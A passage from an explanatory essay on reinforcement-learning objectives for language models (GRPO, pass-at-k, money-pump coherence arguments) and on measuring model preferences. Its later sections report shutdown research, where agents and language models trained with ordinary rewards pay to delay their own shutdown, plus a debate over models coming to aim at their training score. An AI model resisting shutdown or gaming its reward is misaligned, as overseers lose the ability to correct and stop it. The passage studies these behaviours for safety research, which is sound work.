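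Independence can then fail across prompts. Suppose one model always solves problem 1 and solves problem 2 half the time, while another does the reverse. Each has an average arcsine value of 2.36. If a coin toss picks which model answers, each problem has a 75% chance of success and the average value falls to 2.09. (With groups of eight, the arcsine-like value falls from 1.57 to 1.53.) The plain objective gives 0.75 for both models and for the mixture. Mixing two equally good models therefore makes the result worse here, which should not happen under expected utility. When both success rates are below one half, mixing improves the result instead.

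*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, calls the extra weight a question-level difficulty bias. *Olmo 3* follows Dr. GRPO in dropping the division for that reason. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also drops it, because it causes another problem with graded scores. After the division, a group scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 gets the same advantages as a group scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, although the quality gap is ten times as large in the first group. According to the paper, the division is often reasonable for pass-or-fail scores.

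The experimental evidence on dropping it is mixed:

- **Little difference.** *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO in one.
- **A benefit with noisy scores.** *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both quality and variety when the scores came from a Bradley–Terry-style reward model. It had little effect when the scores were sparse and free of noise.
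- **A failure with two rewards.** *GDPO* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Without the division, the share of correctly formatted responses was 0% on average over five runs, against 76.3% with it.

Removing the division restores the plain objective on right-or-wrong tasks, but these results don't show that the plain objective always trains a better model. In the last case, the lower format score reflects unstable learning, since both versions gave credit for correct formatting.

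### Scoring several attempts together

So far, each response has had its own score. Pass-at-k scores k attempts at the same prompt as a set, which succeeds if any of them does. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) motivates it by the way people use models, asking several times and looking for one good answer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the value of the set is:

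pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Two independent attempts that are each right half the time are worth 0.75 together, not 1. The second adds only 0.25, because half the time the first has already succeeded. The responses are therefore valued as a package, and their values are sub-additive, as in Schick's objection to the money pump.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, turn this into a training signal. The model writes n responses, and the algorithm considers every subset of size k. A response earns credit for the amount it adds to the best score in each subset that contains it. With four responses and k = 2, there are six pairs, and the credits are:

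| Correct responses out of four | Credit for each correct response | Credit for each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The same correct response earns less when the other responses in its set are also correct. *RSPO* (2025) uses the term "hitchhiking" for a problem that arises without this adjustment. If every response in a successful set gets the set's full score, training also reinforces wrong responses that happened to be in the same set as a correct one.

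Scoring responses in sets can favour variety even when no single response is better than another. Suppose a question has two possible meanings, X and Y, and the user is equally likely to have intended either. The grader checks both responses in a set against the same meaning.

| Policy | One attempt | Two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer X | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always answer Y | 0.50 | 0.50 |
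| Choose X or Y at random each time | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With two attempts, the mixed policy beats both of its components, so independence over single responses fails. Independence still holds over pairs of responses, because the objective averages a fixed score for each pair. A pair with one X and one Y always succeeds, but a model that samples its attempts independently can't guarantee that pair.

When every attempt at a prompt has the same chance p of success, pass-at-k ranks policies for that prompt in the same order as p. As with GRPO, the difference is in how the objective trades one prompt against another. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a weight of k(1 − p)^(k−1) on each prompt, which is largest for prompts the model seldom solves. The table compares the value of three improvements under different objectives, using the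 large-group figures for GRPO.

| Objective | From 0 to 0.1 | From 0.5 to 0.6 | From 0.9 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GRPO's arcsine | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Pass-at-2 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Pass-at-8 | 0.57 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |

Walder and Karkhanis trained models with k = 1 and with larger values of k, then measured their success with different numbers of attempts. The ARC-AGI-1 tasks in the table are visual puzzles from the benchmark's easy subset. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

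| Model and test | Trained for | One attempt | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, competition mathematics | k = 1 | 22.2 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, competition mathematics | k = 8 | 20.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | k = 1 | 67.4 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | k = 8 | 63.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | k = 1 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | k = 8 | 26.7 | 44.5 |

On mathematics and coding, training for eight attempts improved results with sixteen attempts but worsened them with one, as expected from the objective. On the puzzles, where ordinary training had stalled, it improved both by a wide margin. Walder and Karkhanis think that valuing attempts jointly helped the model explore. The gain on the puzzles is therefore better evidence about how the model finds solutions than about which solutions the objective rewards.

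On any single prompt, both objectives push the model in the same direction, so Barakat and colleagues attribute the drop in single-attempt success to interference between prompts that share the same parameters. Suppose an update raises success on a hard prompt from 0.05 to 0.10 but lowers it on an easy one from 0.90 to 0.80. Average success falls from 0.475 to 0.45, while average pass-at-8 rises from 0.67 to 0.78. They prove that this trade-off can occur when the prompts with extra weight conflict with the average direction of improvement.

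Matrenok and colleagues show that a developer doesn't need to score sets in order to train for them. With right-or-wrong scores and a drift penalty, the best pass-at-k policy is also the best policy for single responses if the reward for a correct response to each prompt is multiplied by k(1 − p*)^(k−1), where p* is the success rate of that best policy. The developer estimates the reference model's success rate for each prompt before training and calculates p* from it. With β at 0.5, moving from k = 1 to k = 2 has these effects:

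| Success rate of the reference model | Best success rate, k = 1 | Best success rate, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

In experiments on mathematics, a method that drew one new response per prompt performed about as well as Walder and Karkhanis's method, which needed at least k responses per prompt. A model can therefore be trained to prefer some sets of attempts over others, even though each reward is for a single response.

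## Whether scoring whole episodes makes a model coherent

The average score of complete responses ranks policies as expected-utility theory requires, but a model trained on that average won't necessarily rank its own options that way. Some writers expect success-driven training to make the model's preferences coherent, since a model with incoherent preferences wastes resources and should score worse. A small money pump example shows when that happens. The calculations below are derived from the update rules, not from experiments.

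### A three-trade money pump

Suppose a model holds A. It prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, and it will pay 1 for any of these swaps. A dealer offers it these three swaps in that order and charges 1 for each. If the model accepts all three, it ends up with A again and has lost 3. Gustafsson (2022) describes the same cycle with a fee only on the last trade.

Suppose a grader scores the whole episode by the money left, treating the three holdings as equally good. A model that accepts each offer half the time scores −1.5 on average, so the full cycle has an advantage of −3 + 1.5 = −1.5. That advantage applies to every acceptance in the cycle, so with a step size of 1, the log-odds of accepting fall by 0.75 at each offer. Training therefore discourages all three trades, including the first, which the model favored in isolation.

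Refusing everything is best only because this grader's scores don't depend on what the model holds. The last column shows the scores if C is worth 2, B 1 and A 0.

| Swaps accepted | Final holding | Score if holdings are equal | Score if holdings differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | C | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | B | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | A | −3 | −3 |

The best result is now a single swap, and two very different policies achieve it:

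- **Acyclic preferences.** The model ranks C above B and B above A, and pays only when the gain exceeds the fee.
- **Attention to earlier trades.** The model accepts the first offer, whatever it is, and refuses the rest. Its choices on a first offer still form a cycle, but it never completes the cycle within an episode.

If every episode starts with A, both policies score 1 and training can't separate them. Starting some episodes with C lets training separate them, because the policy with acyclic preferences keeps C and scores 2, while the other swaps it for B and scores 0.

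Varied starting points thus favour acyclic preferences only because this grader gives each holding a fixed value. Another grader might award 2 for ending one place further round the cycle than the start, and nothing for any other holding. Accepting exactly one swap would then be the best policy from every starting point, and the model's choices between pairs would be fully cyclic. Scoring the whole episode penalises the loss of 3, but it doesn't make the grader's standard acyclic.

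The penalty disappears if each offer is a separate episode, as when the dean made his offers in separate conversations. Suppose each grader values the preferred holding at 2 more than the old one. Each swap then scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the three swaps score +3 in total while the model loses 3.

A model that swaps only for a holding with a higher fixed value can't complete the cycle, however the developer divides the episodes. It would need v(C) > v(A), v(B) > v(C) and v(A) > v(B), which would make v(A) greater than itself. A system that acts only on a critic's fixed estimate for each holding can't complete the cycle either, but temporal-difference learning alone doesn't prevent cycling. If a TD learner earns a reward of 1 for every swap, it can keep collecting reward by going round the cycle, as the simulated bicycle did by riding in circles.

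### Exploitation and incomplete preferences

The general argument for coherence in advanced AI doesn't depend on a particular training method. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) sets it out as follows. If an agent violates any of the expected-utility axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that guarantees a loss. Exploitable systems are less competent, and developers will work hard to make advanced systems competent, so advanced systems will not be open to such losses. They should therefore behave as if they maximise expected utility. Bales adds the premise that knowing this would help predict what the systems will do.

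The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first step in *There are no coherence theorems*, arguing that none of the theorems cited to support it establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences satisfying four axioms fit a utility function, but it doesn't involve exploitation. Dutch book arguments about probability constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

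Completeness requires that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley points out that an agent might do neither. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. If she were indifferent, any improvement to one option would make her prefer it. Thornley calls her attitude a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps can't be an expected-utility maximiser.

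A money pump for completeness exploits such a gap. The agent starts with the egg plus a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg without the dollar. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar. Thornley replies that its preferences don't force it to make both swaps. It can follow a rule never to choose anything it likes less than an option it has turned down. He argues that this rule never requires the agent to act against its strict preferences, provided they are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so Thornley thinks they don't establish those axioms for AI systems either.

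Scoring whole episodes could teach a model this rule. Suppose a grader gives an episode 0 if the model ends up with something worse than it held earlier, and 1 otherwise. The model scores 1 if it keeps the egg and dollar or swaps them for the album, but 0 if it then swaps the album for the egg alone. Training then discourages that sequence of swaps but leaves the model free to choose either the egg or the album. An ordinary grader with a fixed score for each final holding would rank all three, so it would reward complete preferences.

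Bales thinks the money pump for completeness probably works if the aim is only to model an AI system's behaviour. But he still rejects the first step, because nobody has produced a money pump for continuity. Consider an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would never give up B for a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, a 0.01% risk, or a far smaller one. That may be a poor use of money, but the agent doesn't face a guaranteed loss, because it avoids some risk in return.

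Average scores satisfy continuity, but training on samples may not teach a model to handle small risks well. Suppose giving up 0.01 points removes a one-in-a-million risk of a score of −1,000,000. The risk lowers the average score by 1, so removing it is clearly worthwhile. But if the model leaves the risk in place for 100,000 episodes, there is only about a 10% chance that the disaster happens even once. If it never happens, the responses that kept the 0.01 points score higher in every comparison. Training would then push the model to ignore the risk, even though removing it better serves the training objective.

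### Selection for coherent behaviour

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments identify incentives that make coherence more likely, even if they may not prove what an advanced system will be like. A system may correct preferences that defeat one another, and coherent systems may win in competition with others. Designers, or selection procedures that reward success, may also favour more coherent systems. Training on outcome rewards is one such selection procedure.

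Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The assistant upgrades to a $7 version that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for less access than the original $5 bought. A grader that compares the final contract with the first offer can penalise the whole sequence. If separate graders score the upgrade and the discount, each change may look like a good deal.

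Grace attributes to Rohin Shah, among others, the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function, including one that gives 1 to exactly what the agent did and 0 to everything else. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't necessarily lost anything, because she may have wanted the trip. Coherence alone therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour. Grace replies that it can still make some behaviour more likely. If the assistant's internal preferences favour money and gym access, and the sequence wastes both, there is pressure to change the sequence, even though an outsider could invent a utility function that fits it.

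Using an outcome grader settles part of this dispute, because the developer has already decided what counts as a loss. If the score counts money and access, a model that loses them scores lower even if it wanted that exact sequence of contracts. The pressure towards coherence may still be weak. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, and cites the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which people often violate the independence axiom. Training can also discourage only losses that occur in its episodes and lower the score.

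### Reward and what a model comes to want

Even when training penalises incoherence, the model doesn't simply adopt the objective as its goal. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that systems trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. It also argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and is not a utility function that measures how good outcomes are. Rewarding a robot for picking up litter, for instance, strengthens its tendencies to recognise litter, move towards it and put it in the bin.

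In the three-trade example, the drop of 0.75 in log-odds affects whatever led the model to accept. This could be a liking for C, a habit of agreeing to offers or a failure to add up fees. Changing any of these could stop the losses in training, but the resulting models would behave differently from one another in other situations. A model that learned to refuse this dealer might still complete the cycle with another.

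Critics replied that training can still favour a policy that aims at reward. If a system understands how its developers score it, choosing the actions it expects to score well will earn at least as much reward as trying to do the task, and more when the two conflict. Gradient descent should favour that policy over time. Defenders of Turner's view answered that a system may rarely encounter such conflicts. In early training, completing the task and earning reward usually go together, so the system could learn a preference for either or both.

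Other commentators accepted the basic point but doubted it was new, because alignment researchers already distinguished the training objective from any objective the trained system pursues. One suggested separating the learning algorithm's target from the resulting policy's target, since "the agent's goal" could mean either.

How far a model's coherence would extend depends on which side of this dispute is right. A model that aimed at its score and understood the scoring would have a reason to avoid a money pump it had never seen if the loss would lower that score, whereas a model with a collection of learned habits would avoid only the pumps those habits covered.

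One reply also suggested that updating at the end of each episode resembles evolution, which selects dispositions without changing what an animal wants during its life. Temporal-difference learning during an episode would instead resemble learning within a lifetime, which can change what the animal wants as it acts. The analogy fits agents that learn continuously better than it fits current language models. PPO and SAO typically update the policy after complete attempts, even with a critic and bootstrapping, so the model doesn't learn new values partway through a response.

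### Training an agent to choose between lengths at random

An experiment on shutdown shows that reward can also train an agent away from expected-utility coherence. An agent that pursues a goal may resist being switched off because that would stop its progress. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, try to prevent this by giving agents a preference for the better of two trajectories of the same length, but no preference between a short trajectory and a long one.

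On a behavioural definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. Suppose an agent always chooses a short run with two coins over a short run with one, but chooses at random between either of these and a long run with three coins. If it valued the long run and the one-coin short run equally, the extra coin would make it choose the two-coin short run over the long run. It still chooses at random, so its preferences are incomplete and no utility function can represent them.

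The training method groups attempts, which they call mini-episodes, into a longer series called a meta-episode. If the agent collects a coin of value c in mini-episode i, its reward is:

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

N counts how often the agent chose the same length earlier in the series, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected at the chosen length. λ is 0.9 here and is unrelated to bootstrapping. Repeating a length raises N, which lowers the reward. With two lengths, an agent that chose the same one 64 times in a row would earn less than 4% of the normal reward on the 64th attempt.

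Two mini-episodes are enough to show why random choice leads to higher reward. Suppose the agent always collects the best available coins, so c/m is 1. The first reward is 1 whichever length it chooses. The second is 0.949 if it chooses that length again and 1.054 if it switches.

| Policy | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Always choose the short run | 1.949 |
| Always choose the long run | 1.949 |
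| Choose either with probability 0.5 | 2.001 |

Alternating would earn 2.054, but the agent has no record of earlier mini-episodes, so it can't alternate deliberately. As with pass-at-k, the mixed policy scores higher than either of its components, so preferences over single attempts violate independence. If the whole series is treated as the outcome, the objective is still an ordinary average. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected return chooses each available length equally often and collects as much as possible at each.

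The method was tested in a small grid, where an agent moves up, down, left or right to collect coins worth 1, 2 or 3. An attempt lasts four moves, or eight if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. Each agent trained with REINFORCE on 2,048 series of 64 attempts, with a separate adjustable policy for each situation. Ten agents received the special reward, and ten received an ordinary reward equal to the value of each coin they collected.

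Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is, from 0 for a fixed choice to 1 for an even split. Usefulness is the share of available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. The figures are averages.

| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Special | 0.995 | 0.900 |

Agents with the ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time and collected the coin worth 3. Agents with the special reward pressed it about half the time, collecting the coin worth 3 when they did and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that usefulness, the measure of performance, is relative to episode length. An agent that splits its attempts evenly between those two coins can have perfect usefulness but collects 2.5 on average, compared with 3 for an agent that always presses the button.

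Thornley and colleagues also left out the division by m in a grid with one coin at each length. They kept one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so the method doesn't need a precise estimate of m. But they trained new agents for each value, so this doesn't test whether one trained agent keeps choosing at random when someone improves one of its options.

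They chose a policy gradient method because standard methods that pick the action with the highest learned value can't learn a policy that randomizes among actions. Turning the values into probabilities doesn't solve this, because clearly bad actions would keep a noticeable chance of being chosen. This limitation comes from how a system uses its values, so it applies whether they come from bootstrapping or observed returns.

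### From grids to language models

Actor-critic methods train a separate policy, so they can learn random behaviour. But with the special reward, the same position in the grid can have different values in different mini-episodes, and the critic can't observe which mini-episode it is in. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, feared that the critic's estimates would oscillate and make training unstable. They trained agents with two actor-critic methods, PPO and A2C, on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones.

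They also fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter language models using a version of leave-one-out, which has no critic. Each prompt described a task, such as writing a policy memo, and offered four options: a better and a worse result at each of two lengths. The table uses the results from the later account of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, which tested the language models on 500 new prompts.

| System | Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
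|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agent | Ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO agent | Special reward | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C agent | Ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C agent | Special reward | 0.769 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B | Before fine-tuning | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | Special reward | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Before fine-tuning | 0.709 | 0.944 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Special reward | 0.999 | 1.000 |

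Training with a critic therefore didn't prevent the agents from learning the intended pattern. The language models scored higher, but this doesn't show that leave-one-out works better, because the models chose among four labelled options while the agents had to navigate unfamiliar grids.

Another test put the models' new behaviour in conflict with maximising expected score. In one prompt, the model has a 60% chance of being shut down early, when its speech for a mayor would score 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down later, when the speech would score 9. It can spend effort to change these chances to 30% and 70%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8.

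| Choice | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Pay to change them | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises expected score pays, while an agent that is neutral about length refuses because paying gives it a worse result at both times. Before training, Qwen's average probability of paying was 0.62 and Llama's was 0.42. Training cut these to 0.30 and 0.23. For each model, the share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less.

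The training prompts contained no uncertain shutdown times, so this behaviour generalised beyond them, but only partly, since a fully neutral model would never give anything up to influence when it is shut down. The result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always pushes a model towards maximising the expected score on each task, because the developers chose a reward that favoured random choice and the models learned to choose at random.

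### Measuring the preferences of language models

Other researchers have measured preferences that developers didn't deliberately train. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and sampled repeatedly. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

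P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more closely those choices follow a single noisy ranking. The formula fit larger models better. The chance that a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% if every choice were made by coin flip.

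Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utility that models assigned to gambles with the average utility of the possible results. The two were closer in larger models, whether the prompt stated the probabilities or the model had to infer them. When models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the measured preferences have some influence on behaviour but do not account for many of the models' choices.

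One of their tests looked for something like a value function, which values a situation by what it is likely to lead to. Each of 20 scenarios had two starting situations and two final ones, with stated chances of moving from each starting situation to each final one. Larger models valued the starting situations more nearly as a value function would. The pattern disappeared when the stated chances were unrealistic. But a model could learn this pattern from text about means and ends, so it isn't evidence that the model learned by temporal differences.

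The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy, measuring how confidently and consistently a model chose across wordings. A forced choice can't reveal a preferential gap, because the model has to name an option even if it has no preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same criticism of the human comparisons used to train AI systems. To look for a gap, an experimenter could improve one option slightly and see whether an uncertain choice becomes a firm one.

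Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute the idea that a model's preferences come from a single noisy ranking. They asked seven open models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Their test relies on the fact that, under a single ranking with independent random noise, a model that chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time must choose A over C at least 70% of the time.

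The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. When Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and order of the options fixed, violations remained significant for every model and area.

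This finding is compatible with a low rate of cycles. If the model in the 60% and 70% example chose A over C only 55% of the time, it would break the rule without forming a cycle. The two studies also used different models and questions. Violations appeared even for facts such as city populations, so some of them may reflect faulty knowledge or judgement rather than conflicting values.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model behaves as if it draws on several consistent rankings. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On moral dilemmas, the estimated effective number of rankings was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The DeepSeek estimate is less certain because their method became less accurate on artificial data with five rankings.

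If a model switches between rankings, how exploitable it is depends on when it switches. Suppose its rankings are the three from the Condorcet cycle, ABC, BCA and CAB, each equally likely. Each trade in the three-trade pump is an improvement under two of them. A model that draws a new ranking for every offer completes the cycle with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. A model that keeps one ranking for the whole episode never completes it. Comparisons made in separate prompts can't show whether a model keeps one ranking throughout a long interaction or draws new ones.

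A narrower set of choices produced more consistent results. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by an expected return and a measure of risk. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive and continuous, and all the models were averse to risk. Consistency is easier to achieve with two numbers per option than with jokes or moral dilemmas, because any fixed formula that combines return and risk gives a transitive ranking.

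The same models often failed a test called independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition differs from the independence axiom of expected utility, which concerns mixing gambles. Adding an investment that was clearly worse than another could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Moving an option to a different place in the list could also change its value. Buchanan and Foster found that the order of preference usually stayed the same, so these changes affected the model's choice mainly when it was nearly indifferent. Their measure of completeness checks only whether the model picks an option from the menu, so it can't detect preferential gaps either.

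*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) built money pumps that extract value from language models with intransitive preferences. It also describes tests in which models widely violated rationality axioms but did substantially better when they used more reasoning tokens. Extra reasoning may help a model compare its options before answering, but this result doesn't show which training made the reasoning useful.

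### The missing comparison between training methods

None of these studies compares models that differ only in whether training used temporal-difference targets or observed outcomes. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) comes closest to comparing models by stage of training. It tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 models, which generally satisfied transitivity. All the violations were in the Chat and Instruct versions, which had been trained further to follow instructions.

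A strong pressure towards coherence should produce the opposite result. But the later training changes many things, including the examples a model imitates and how readily it answers a forced choice, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the violations. It also provides no evidence about the effect of bootstrapping.

A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same prompts and whole-episode scores, changing only lambda. Training would have to continue until both copies scored equally well, because otherwise a difference between them might only show that one had learned faster. The experimenter could then offer each copy single swaps from every starting holding, and the full series of swaps both within one episode and across several. Replacing one part of a sequence at a time would test for additive preferences, and slightly improving one option would test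 for preferential gaps.
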